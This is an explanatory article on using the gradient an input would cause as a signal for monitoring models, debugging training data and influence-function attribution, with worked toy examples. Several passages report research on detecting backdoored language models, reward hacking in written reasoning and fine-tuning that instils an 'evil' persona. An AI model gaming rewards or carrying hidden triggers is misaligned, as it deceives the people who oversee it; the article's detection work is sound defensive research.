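# What a model would learn from an input, as a signal for monitoring and interpretability

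## The update an input would cause, and the questions it can answer

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its internal numbers in many small steps until its outputs come close to those in a set of examples. A *would-be update* is the change that one input would make to those numbers if someone trained the model on it. An engineer can compute and study this update for any input, including a request a user has just sent, without changing the model. Researchers use would-be updates to monitor models in operation, to inspect training data, and sometimes to find out where a behaviour came from.

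Most monitoring examines what a model computes while it processes an input, not how training on that input would change the model. Even in a classifier with only two weights, the computation and the update can differ in what they show about an input.

### Parameters, loss and one step of training

A model's *parameters*, or weights, are numbers that are learned in training and stay fixed while people use the model. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next. The *loss* is a single number that measures how badly the output matches a *target*, which may be a true label, the model's own answer or a fixed test response. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target. Language models use it too. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in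 *Speech and Language Processing* that predicting the next word is classification, with every word in the vocabulary as a class.

The *gradient* of the loss with respect to the parameters lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. When the loss comes from a single input, the result is a *per-example gradient*. It points uphill, so training by *gradient descent* moves the other way:

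new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. In a deep network, backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss, one layer at a time.

Jurafsky and Martin work through one training step for a classifier of film reviews whose weights all start at zero. The review contains three positive words and two negative ones, and its label is "positive". With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on positive words rises to 0.15 and the weight on negative words to 0.10. The classifier now wrongly counts negative words as evidence of a positive review, because this positive review contained some. Jurafsky and Martin expect later examples to correct the error, but for someone inspecting training data, it may be the most interesting part of the step.

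An engineer can compute a gradient without using it to update the model. *Optimizing Model Parameters*, a tutorial for the widely used software library PyTorch, separates the two operations. Calling `loss.backward()` stores a gradient for each parameter, `optimizer.step()` changes the parameters, and `optimizer.zero_grad()` clears the stored gradients. A monitor can call `loss.backward()`, copy the gradients it needs, and then clear the stored ones without calling `optimizer.step()`.

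### Three inputs to a small classifier

A logistic classifier returns the probability that an input belongs to class 1. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the products into a score z, and converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose training has left it with weights (2, 0) and no constant term, so its output depends only on the first feature. The gradient is the error times the input, (p − y)x, where y is the label and x is the input.

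Of the three inputs below, A is already learned, C contains a new cue, and D has a disputed label.

| Input | Features | Label | Probability of class 1 | Loss | Gradient for the weights | Weights after one step, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 | (−0.12, 0) | (2.01, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | (0, −0.50) | (2, 0.05) |
| D | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.88 | 2.13 | (0.88, 0) | (1.91, 0) |

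Input A would change almost nothing, since the classifier already gives the right answer with some confidence. The same thing happens in real language models, where it can cause problems. *Understanding or Memorizing?*, a 2026 study of German definite articles, uses gradients from language models to train a further model. The language models often gave the correct article such a high probability that the gradients nearly vanished and the further training became unstable. The study therefore uses a different article as the target, which the models give a lower probability and which produces a larger gradient.

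Input C has only the second feature, whose weight is zero, so the classifier returns 0.50. One training step on C would raise that weight to 0.05. The classifier would then use a feature that had not affected its output before, and further steps on similar inputs would increase that weight further.

Input D has the same features as A but a different label, so every value the classifier computes before the loss is the same for both. The gradient for D points in the opposite direction from A's and is about seven times as long. Either the label is wrong and training on D would weaken a correct weight, or the label is right and the classifier is confidently wrong. The gradient cannot show which is true, but it does mark D as worth checking.

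The difference between A and D comes entirely from the label. Inputs in deployment usually have no label, and if a monitor uses the classifier's own answer as the target instead, it can't distinguish D from A. The choice of target therefore partly determines what the hypothetical update can reveal.

### Gradients with respect to what?

So far, "gradient" has meant the gradient with respect to the parameters. Papers also use the word for two other quantities, so readers need to check carefully which one a result concerns.

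An *activation gradient* is the rate at which the loss would change if an activation changed slightly. Gradient descent changes activations only indirectly, by changing weights. An *input gradient* is the same rate for a change to the input. In a language model, the input here means the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens (words or pieces of words), because a word itself can't change by a small amount. Researchers use input gradients to rank the words of a prompt by their effect on an answer. Both gradients are easy to confuse with the parameter gradient because the arithmetic is nearly the same. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) applies one sensitivity score to inputs, activations and parameters alike. But the parameter gradient is the only one of the three that an optimizer would turn into a weight update.

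The small classifier shows how much the input gradient and the parameter gradient can differ. Its input gradient is (p − y)w, the error times the weights, which is (−0.24, 0) for A, (−1, 0) for C and (1.76, 0) for D. For C, the input gradient lies along the first feature and the parameter gradient along the second. Lowering the loss by editing the input would mean adding more of the first feature, which the classifier already uses, while lowering it by editing the classifier would mean giving weight to the second, which the input has. Because the input gradient here is always a multiple of the existing weights, it can never point to a feature the classifier ignores, so it doesn't show that training on C would make the classifier start relying on the second feature.

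Something similar holds inside a language model. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) derives the gradients for the weights and the activation in the final layer, where each possible next word has its own list of weights. The gradient for a word's weights is the error on that word times the activation. The gradient for the activation is the sum, over all words, of each word's error times its weights. Both gradients depend on the target because they contain the error, while the activation itself does not. Drechsel and Herbold (2026) give an example of the A-and-D situation in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*. They compare "she" with "he" as the next word in the same sentence, and the activations just before that word are identical whichever target they choose. To get different activations, they have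 to include the word in the input.

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, is an example of this mixed vocabulary. It includes a chart, presented as the dissection of a gradient update, of what a model would learn from a text that does basic maths in pirate speech. The components include maths, pirate talk, encouraging language and sentences that open with "So". Goodfire obtained them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that re-describes a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a *feature*, and many have a readable meaning. Goodfire scored each feature by how well it matches the gradient in the residual stream, the running set of activations that each layer of the model reads and adds to. The chart therefore shows an activation gradient, labelled with concepts. It indicates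 how the activations would have to change to lower the loss, and working out the change in the weights takes a further calculation.

That pressure affects what a model learns. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) studied a language model during *fine-tuning* (further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset). Their data taught an "evil" persona, and they measured how well the activation gradient aligned with a direction in activation space associated with that persona. When they forced the sign of the gradient's component along that direction, the model acquired more or less of the persona, as they had predicted. But when they removed the component, one of the two defences they studied only weakened and the other kept working, so the activation gradient along a single direction only partly explains what training does.

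Grant and colleagues fine-tuned with *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), a common way to save memory. LoRA keeps the original weights frozen and, for each weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, adapters of rank 64, which they used, have about 3% as many numbers to train as the full matrix. An update can only change the parameters being trained, so the same input would cause a different update under LoRA than under full fine-tuning.

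### What someone might want to know

An operator who has to allow or block a request may not know what an attack would look like, and wants to know only whether the model is handling the input in its usual way. The standard test case is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) starts from a *trusted set*, a small collection of inputs that the model is known to process normally. The method varies the parameters slightly, checks whether the loss on the new input rises and falls together with the losses on the trusted ones, and flags the input if the connection is weak. To a first approximation this compares gradients, and it belongs to the family of influence functions, which estimate how giving one example more weight would change behaviour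 on another.

Keenan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.98 or more on backdoored language models across the types of backdoor they tried. *AUROC* is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An operator would also need to know the number of false alarms per real attack, because that depends heavily on how common attacks are and AUROC does not.

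Sometimes the kind of fault is already known, and the decision is whether to show an answer or hold it back for checking. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) looks for hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. It averages the gradients of labelled examples into three *reference gradients*, for questions the model answers correctly, questions it gets wrong and questions it declines. It then scores a new question by how closely its gradient resembles each of these. Because the right answer to the new question is unknown, the gradient is computed with a fixed opening word, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", as the target. Across eleven models, the AUROC for telling correct from incorrect answers ranges from 0.78 to 0.86. That is high enough to help decide which answers to check, but too low for a system that must act alone. The obvious alternative is a *probe*, a small classifier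 trained on the model's activations, which needs no backward pass.

A team preparing a dataset faces a different choice: whether to keep, relabel or drop an example. To decide, they need to know what the example would teach. Input D is the simplest case, and *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) searches image datasets for examples like it. The method compares each image's gradient with the average gradient of the other images under the same label. It leaves the image's own gradient out of the average so that it can't count as evidence for its own label. It is harder to guess what a whole dataset would teach. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* examined about 260,000 preference pairs, each with one response marked as better than the other, and found that the dataset would make models more willing to answer harmful requests. Many of the pairs responsible presented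 the request as fiction. Goodfire based this prediction on the concepts a model computes as it processes the data, so predicting what data will teach doesn't have to start from a parameter gradient.

Auditors usually arrive after training, when a model already does something it should not. They want to know which training examples taught the behaviour, so that the developer can remove them and retrain. Scoring examples in this way is called *data attribution*. In one case, a probe did this better than gradient-based methods, which seem the natural choice because training examples change a model through gradients. Goodfire used the probe to find the data responsible when OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, began complying with harmful requests it used to refuse. Filtering that data out and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%. Once trained, the probe cost a tenth as much as the gradient-based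 methods.

An auditor may also ask how the model came to learn something, and answering that requires a record of the training run. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) splits the gradient into three components, according to the path by which the loss reaches the parameters. It then estimates how strongly each component pushed the model towards a given feature at every step, and sums these estimates over training. The totals give a developer some idea of which part of the training signal to change in the next run.

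## Computing the update for one input

A request to a deployed model comes without a correct answer, so an engineer first has to decide what to compute the loss against. The engineer then chooses which parameters to compute the gradient for and how to store it, since a full gradient is as large as the model. The gradient is still not the update itself, because most training modifies gradients before applying them.

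### Choosing a target

The simplest target is the model's own prediction. *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing which unlabelled examples to send to human labellers, uses the current model's prediction as the label. In the two-weight classifier, the gradient is (p − y)x. If the classifier predicts class 1 and the monitor sets y = 1, the gradient's length is 1 − p times the length of the input. The table shows how this length shrinks for the input (1, 0) as the classifier becomes more confident, and includes two other targets for comparison.

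| Probability of class 1 | Gradient length, own prediction as target | Gradient length, fixed label 0 | Gradient length, half-and-half label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.499 |

When the target is the classifier's own prediction, a confident error produces almost no gradient, and confident errors are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. The gradient's length also adds no information here, because 1 − p is available from the output without a backward pass. The other two columns also depend only on p. The gradient can add information beyond the classifier's confidence only if its direction differs between inputs, as it did between A and C.

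Drawing the label at random from the model's own probabilities doesn't help either. The classifier gets label 1 with probability p and label 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average gradient is p(p − 1)x + (1 − p)px = 0. Random labels are still useful for estimating curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimate that relies on the spread of these gradients rather than their average.

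Some researchers have therefore looked for labels that produce a larger update. *Gradient-based Novelty Detection Boosted by Self-supervised Binary Classification* (2021) assigns unfamiliar inputs the class to which the model gives the lowest probability on average. This moved their scores away from those of familiar inputs and improved detection. But the method needs a second classifier to first guess which inputs are unfamiliar. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) keeps the predicted label when the model's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise picks a label at random.

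Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, use a *confounding label*, which mixes several classes, so they don't need to know the input's true class. They expected larger gradients from inputs that the network's learned features represent poorly, and used this to detect unfamiliar, adversarial and corrupted images. But the opposite happens in the two-weight classifier, where a half-and-half label gives the unfamiliar input C a gradient of exactly zero and the familiar input A a substantial one. Anyone who uses a mixed label therefore has to measure which gradient sizes are normal for that label and model before interpreting the size of a gradient.

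Language models offer more options, because the target can be a whole response. Kamat and colleagues compute the loss only over their fixed opening word, so every question has the same target. They trained predictors on twelve combinations of opening word and reference gradient, and accuracy varied by less than two percentage points. The drawback is that the gradient does not depend on the model's answer, so a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question get the same gradient.

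To judge a particular answer, the monitor has to use that answer as the target. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this for reasoning that may have earned its reward through a loophole. It computes the gradient for the written reasoning, given the prompt. The shrinking shown in the table then applies to each token separately. The error is near zero where the model gave the written token a probability near 1, so most of the gradient comes from tokens where the model could easily have written something else.

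A live input comes with its own labels in one case, next-token prediction, where the labels are the tokens of the text. The example query in *Gradient Collection*, a documentation page for the data-attribution library Bergson, passes the query's own tokens as the labels. The resulting gradient describes what the model would learn from reading the text, so it is better suited to questions about training data than to questions about whether the model handled a request properly.

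### Choosing the parameters

Few methods compute the would-be update for every parameter. Kamat and colleagues use only one weight matrix per layer, which writes the output of the layer's feed-forward block back into the residual stream. They report that the final five layers hold over 97% of the useful signal. But the first five layers alone reach 96–97% of the full accuracy, so the signal seems to be repeated throughout the network rather than concentrated in the late layers.

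Wang and colleagues also use five layers, but they choose the ones whose output activations differ most from their input activations. At all five checkpoints they compared on a logical-reasoning dataset, detection of loophole-seeking was better with these layers than with every layer. F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 83 with the selected layers and 73 with every layer at the earliest checkpoint, and 77 and 72 at the last. Using the selected layers was also about 3.6 times as fast.

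Within those layers, Wang and colleagues don't differentiate the original weights at all. They add low-rank adapters and take the gradient for those. In symbols, LoRA turns a frozen weight matrix W₀ into

W = W₀ + cBA

where A reduces the input to r numbers, B expands them to the layer's output width, and c is a fixed scale. Let G be the gradient that W would receive if it were trainable. By the chain rule,

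gradient for B = c G Aᵀ  and  gradient for A = c Bᵀ G

Standard LoRA initializes A with random numbers and B with zeros, so the adapter changes nothing at the start. The gradient for A is then zero for every input, because B multiplies any change to A by zero. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* that ranking a new adapter's parameters by gradient therefore selects only from B. In all seven of their runs, training a random tenth of B caused less forgetting of earlier tasks, measured by loss, than training the tenth with the largest gradients. The results for accuracy were inconclusive.

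At the first step, then, A's gradient is zero, and B's gradient contains only part of the information in G. The step moves B from zero to −ηcGAᵀ, which changes W by −ηc²GAᵀA, whereas full training would change it by −ηG. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) describes AᵀA as a fixed compression that LoRA applies to every gradient. *LoRA-FA* (2023) calculates that a random subspace of r dimensions out of m keeps, on average, r/m of a gradient's squared length. For an adapter of rank 32 on a layer with 4,096 inputs, that is less than 1%.

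Training does not necessarily reveal the rest of the gradient, because A barely moves during fine-tuning, according to earlier work cited in *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026). Another remedy is to start the adapter from the main directions of the existing weights, which makes B non-zero. According to *LoRA-FA*, directions chosen this way can miss some gradients entirely, whereas random ones almost never do. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, first trains the adapter briefly on a random 5% of the data, which moves B away from zero. Results were worse without this step.

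### From a layer's gradient to a few kilobytes

Most of a language model's parameters sit in linear layers, whose gradients have a simple structure. A linear layer turns an input activation a into an output z = Wa, so each output is zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼaⱼ. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only through zᵢ, and it does so in proportion to aⱼ. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to zᵢ, then

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = gᵢaⱼ

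The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore gaᵀ, the *outer product* of the error passed back to the layer and the activation that went into it. The two-weight classifier is the smallest case, with p − y as the error and x as the activation. A text has many tokens, which all pass through the same weights, so their contributions add up:

gradient for W = Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ

Activations supply one of the two factors in every weight gradient, so a monitor that reads activations already has that factor. The backward pass supplies the other. Summing over tokens loses information, because two tokens that push the same weight in opposite directions can cancel out.

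*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to save space. Storing a and g for every token takes T(Nᵢ + Nₒ) numbers, where T is the number of tokens and Nᵢ and Nₒ are the layer's input and output widths. Storing the full matrix takes NᵢNₒ. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a text of 200 tokens, a and g need about a tenth of the space that the full matrix does. Above 2,048 tokens, the full matrix needs less space.

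Neither form is small enough to keep for many examples. At 2 bytes per number, the gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB per example, so a million examples would need 16 petabytes. The usual solution is *random projection*, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed random matrix to produce a short list of numbers. With 1,024 numbers of 4 bytes each, an example takes 4 KB and a million examples take about 4 GB.

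Random projection preserves the dot products between gradients on average. Suppose each projected number is the sum of a gradient's entries after a coin toss has given each entry a plus or minus sign, with the same tosses used for every gradient. For two gradients u and v, multiply their projected numbers together. Matching entries have the same sign, so the signs cancel and leave uᵢvᵢ. Mismatched entries have independent signs, so their products uᵢvⱼ average to zero. The expected product is therefore the dot product u·v, which, together with the gradients' lengths, determines the angle between them.

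A single projected number gives a very noisy estimate, and averaging over k of them shrinks the error to roughly 1/√k. For two unrelated gradients, whose true cosine is zero, 1,024 numbers typically give an estimate within about 0.03 of zero, and the 8,192 that Xia and colleagues keep give one within about 0.01. Differences in cosine smaller than these errors are probably noise. The error depends on k, not on the size of the model, so the method works for models with billions of parameters. The guarantee covers lengths and angles, but *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) stresses that it doesn't by itself cover scores that also correct for curvature.

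A single random matrix for an 8-billion-parameter gradient would have about 8 trillion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues instead project each weight matrix's gradient from both sides, with one small random matrix for the outputs and another for the inputs. Two 32 by 4,096 matrices reduce a 4,096 by 4,096 gradient to 32 by 32, or 1,024 numbers. Because of the outer product, software can apply them to g and a separately without building the full gradient. This method loses some precision on short texts. With only 32 random directions per side, the typical error in comparing two activations is about 0.18, which has to be averaged out over many tokens or layers. An untrained adapter of rank 32 has the same limitation, since its matrix A is a random projection of the inputs. Both methods must use the same random numbers for every example, or the results can't be compared.

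The last choice is whether to keep the gradient's length. Xia and colleagues found that gradients get shorter as responses get longer, because they average the loss over tokens and the tokens' gradients partly cancel. Ranking data by dot product therefore favoured short examples and led to markedly worse models, so they switched to cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length. Wang and colleagues sum the loss over tokens instead of averaging it, and also discard the gradient's length.

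The gradient's direction alone is usually better for recognising a kind of behaviour. But its length indicates how much an input would change the model, and several of the novelty detectors above depend on it. Dividing by the length also makes an input that would teach the model almost nothing, such as A, look as important as any other, and the direction of a near-zero gradient may be mostly rounding error. Storing the length as one extra number alongside the direction avoids having to choose between them.

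### Why the gradient is not yet the update

In the first section, an update was the gradient times a learning rate. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradients (m) and one of their squares (v):

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
step = −η m / (√v + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and Adam also corrects both averages during the first steps. The division boosts parameters whose gradients are usually small. Suppose an input has the gradient (0.10, 0.02), and √v from past gradients is 0.50 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. The raw gradient is mostly along the first weight, but the division turns it into (0.2, 2.0), which is almost entirely along the second. A rarely used weight, like the one that C would switch on, can therefore move much further than the size of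 its gradient would imply.

The running average m also includes gradients from earlier batches. At the common setting β₁ = 0.9, the current gradient makes up only a tenth of m. The weights would therefore change even if the input's gradient were zero, and it would be a mistake to attribute that change to the input.

Xia and colleagues use their warm-up run to obtain realistic values of m and v, then compare Adam steps instead of raw gradients for the candidate training examples. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient separately and non-linearly, so the rescaling has to come before a random projection, which mixes parameters together. Liu and colleagues avoid this constraint by keeping a random subset of the gradient's entries, each still tied to its own parameter, and rescaling only those. Someone who monitors a model from its released weights usually has no record of m and v, in which case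 the raw gradient is the best available substitute for the Adam step.

Training also averages over batches. In a batch of 32, each example's gradient has a weight of 1/32, and the other 31 gradients may reinforce or cancel it. The contributions add up under plain gradient descent, so each example's share of the update is well defined, but they don't under Adam because its rescaling depends on the whole batch.

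Reinforcement learning adds a weight that can reverse the update's direction. In GRPO, a common method for language models, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and each response gets an *advantage*, which multiplies the gradient of its log-probability. In the simplest version, the advantage is the response's reward minus the group's average. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. If all four earn 1, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

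A gradient fingerprint like that of Wang and colleagues omits this weight, so it describes what the model would learn from imitating the response, which may differ from what it learned from reinforcement learning. For example, once every response to a prompt uses the same loophole and earns full reward, each response still has a distinctive gradient, but none reinforces the loophole further.

### Cost and software

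The outer product also helps give a rough estimate of how much computation the gradient takes. In the forward pass, a linear layer multiplies its weights by the activations once. The backward pass needs two multiplications of about the same size, one to send the error to the layer below (Wᵀg) and one to form the weight gradient (gaᵀ). A full gradient therefore takes about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass. It also takes more memory, because the activations must be stored until the backward pass reaches them.

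In practice the overhead can be lower. Kamat and colleagues, who need the weight gradient for only one matrix per layer, measured about 2.0 times the normal inference time with all layers and 1.5 times with the last five. Methods that sample several answers and compare them take five to ten times the normal time. The first five layers detect errors nearly as well, but using only them wouldn't reduce the time in the same way, because backpropagation has to go through the whole network to reach them. Adapters shrink the stored gradient, but backpropagation must still go through the frozen weights, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that LoRA doesn't reduce the overall computational complexity of training.

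Training needs only the sum of the gradients in a batch, so a standard backward pass doesn't return each example's gradient separately. Data attribution libraries get the separate gradients with *hooks*, small functions that run whenever a layer does. One hook records the layer's input and another records the error passed back to it. For each example, the outer product of the two gives the gradient for that layer.

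*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) is one such library. It can project gradients and save them to disk for later searches, or compare each gradient with a set of known ones and then discard it, which takes little storage. It handles adapters, single attention heads and individual tokens. It can also weight gradients by reward, which is useful for behaviour that no loss function describes. In that case, another model scores responses for how strongly they show the behaviour, and those scores serve as the rewards. Bergson can also collect gradients during a training run, with an overhead of about 17%.

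Liu and colleagues' library, dattri-LLM, attaches to an existing training loop without changes to the loop's code. For each layer and operation, it uses either the factors or the full matrix, whichever it estimates will need fewer resources. In their benchmark on four H200 GPUs, with texts of 512 tokens and plain gradient comparison, dattri-LLM processed 613 texts per second for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 6.9 for one with 110 billion. Bergson processed 69 and 4.9, so dattri-LLM's advantage was much smaller for the largest model.

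Both libraries are designed for scoring training data, not screening live requests. Their hooks will work on a single request, but the engineer has to supply the target and decide which scores should raise an alarm.

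## Comparing two updates: dot products, curvature and influence functions

A single gradient is hard to interpret, so most methods compare it with others. The simplest comparison is the dot product, which predicts how one small training step on one input would change the loss on another. Influence functions instead estimate the result of retraining the model to convergence. The two methods can rank the same examples in opposite orders.

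### One small step

Let g be the gradient of the loss on an example z, and g′ the gradient of the loss on another example z′, both at the model's current parameters θ. For a small change δ in the parameters, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

loss on z′ at θ + δ ≈ loss on z′ at θ + g′ᵀδ

where g′ᵀδ is the dot product of g′ and δ. A step of gradient descent on z sets δ = −ηg, so

change in loss on z′ ≈ −η g′ᵀg

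Training on z also lowers the loss on z′ if the dot product g′ᵀg is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative. In the two-weight classifier, inputs A and D have gradients (−0.12, 0) and (0.88, 0), whose dot product is about −0.105. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on D should raise the loss on A by 0.0105, and the exact rise is 0.0109. The difference comes from the terms the expansion leaves out, which grow with the square of the step. The gradient for C is at right angles to the other two, so a step on C doesn't change the loss on A or D.

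The prediction holds only for the parameters used to compute the gradients, so some methods add up such predictions over checkpoints saved during training.

### Retraining until the model settles

A step on z does not account for its effect on the other training examples. If training continued, their gradients would counteract the step wherever it had increased their loss, until the model reached a new equilibrium. The influence function estimates that equilibrium.

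Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and suppose training has reached its minimum θ*, where the gradient of J is zero. Now give z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L is the loss on a single example. At the new minimum θ(ε), the gradient is zero again:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term becomes H·dθ/dε, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The second becomes g. So H·dθ/dε + g = 0, which gives

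dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g

and, by the chain rule,

change in loss on z′ ≈ −ε g′ᵀH⁻¹g

Adding another copy of z to the data corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N. As with the dot product, a positive value of g′ᵀH⁻¹g means that z helps the model with z′. The two scores differ only in the inverse Hessian, which divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector of H by the curvature in that direction.

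That division can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two weights and H = diag(100, 1), so the average loss has 100 times as much curvature along the first weight as along the second. The query z′ has gradient (1, 1), training example a has gradient (1, 0), and training example b has gradient (0, 0.5).

| Score | Example a | Example b |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 | 0.5 |
| Influence, no damping | 0.01 | 0.5 |
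| Influence, damping 1 | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| Influence, damping 98 | 0.00505 | 0.00505 |
| Influence, damping 10,000 | 0.000099 | 0.000050 |

Example a's dot product is twice b's, but its influence is only a fiftieth of b's. This is because a pushes on a weight that the rest of the data tightly constrains, while b pushes half as hard on a weight that the rest of the data barely constrains.

The order changes over the course of gradient descent. After k steps, the parameters have moved along a direction with curvature h in proportion to (1 − (1 − ηh)ᵏ)/h. With a learning rate of 0.01, the effect on the query after one step, per unit of extra weight, is 0.01 for a and 0.005 for b, the same two-to-one ratio as the dot products. The effect of a never exceeds 0.01, but the effect of b reaches 0.0149 after three steps, 0.32 after a hundred and eventually 0.5. The influence function describes the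 effects at the end of this process.

In a real network, high-curvature directions are those in which a small change disturbs the model's outputs on much of its training data. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses influence scores to weight the examples behind an intervention on a model's activations. It describes the correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly. This usually helps when looking for the source of one particular behaviour.

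### What damping does

The last three rows of the table add a constant λ to every curvature before dividing, which is called *damping*. The score becomes g′ᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g. Without damping, a curvature of 0.0001 would multiply that direction's contribution, including any rounding error, by 10,000, and a direction with zero curvature would make H impossible to invert. Networks with more parameters than training examples have many such directions.

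Damping also changes what the score estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the training objective. The score then describes retraining that keeps the parameters near their current values. They compare this to limiting the number of training steps.

Damping barely affects a, because 1 is small next to 100, but it halves the score of b. At a damping of 98 the two examples tie, and above that a leads again. When λ is much larger than every curvature, the score is approximately the dot product divided by λ. The same data and model can therefore give either order, so a published ranking is hard to interpret without its damping value.

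### From statistics to deep learning

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how much an estimate depends on a few unusual observations. Frank Hampel introduced them in 1974, and R. Dennis Cook applied them to regression in 1977. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017, using them to explain predictions, find mislabelled training examples and construct poisoned ones. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) points out that Koh and Liang's evidence that the method worked on a deep network came from a model with 2,600 parameters.

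Even for models that satisfy the assumptions, the estimate is exact only for very small changes in an example's weight. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) notes that influence functions often capture the pattern of changes caused by removing an example but underestimate their size, especially in high dimensions. One reason is that removing an example also removes its contribution to the Hessian. In logistic regression, the one-step Newton estimate corrects for this by dividing the influence estimate by one minus the example's *leverage*, the share of the curvature that the example supplies. A leverage of 0.5 therefore doubles the estimated effect.

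### EK-FAC: a Hessian small enough to invert

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert. An engineer can reduce the work a little by computing H⁻¹g′ once for the query and then taking its dot product with each training gradient. Older solvers approximate H⁻¹g′ by repeated correction, but each round takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and accurate results often require thousands of rounds.

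In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation that needs less compute, which let them apply the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million in the largest earlier attempt. They first replace H with the *Gauss-Newton Hessian* G, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For cross-entropy, G never has negative curvature. It also equals the average outer product of a gradient with itself when the labels are drawn at random from the model's own probabilities, as in the previous section.

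The next simplification, *K-FAC*, uses the structure of a linear layer, whose gradient is the outer product of an error g and an activation a. The curvature between two weights is then an average of four factors, which K-FAC splits in two:

average of (gᵢaⱼ)(gₖaₗ) ≈ average of gᵢgₖ × average of aⱼaₗ

This assumes that errors and activations vary independently. K-FAC also ignores curvature between layers. With these simplifications, a 4,096 by 4,096 layer needs two matrices with 34 million entries in total, instead of one with 280 trillion. If S is the matrix of averages for the errors, A is the matrix of averages for the activations and V is the query's gradient for the layer, then H⁻¹g′ becomes S⁻¹VA⁻¹, which ordinary software can compute.

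*EK-FAC*, the version that Grosse and colleagues use, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one without the independence assumption. For text, it uses gradients summed over tokens, because tokens in the same passage are far from independent. The curvature along each direction is then right on average, but the directions may still be wrong, and more data doesn't correct them.

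EK-FAC needs extra memory equal to about three times the size of the weights for a square layer, and just over five times for a layer whose output is four times as wide as its input. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the feed-forward layers and treated attention as fixed, so they probably missed some influence. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older solver and took a small fraction of the computation.

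After handling the Hessian, the step that needed the most compute was calculating the training gradients. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining itself, and the usual approach repeats it for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first kept only the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little compute, but it misses cases where a model generalises between texts with few words in common. The second compressed the query gradients to rank 32 with almost no loss, so that hundreds fit in memory and could share one pass over the training data.

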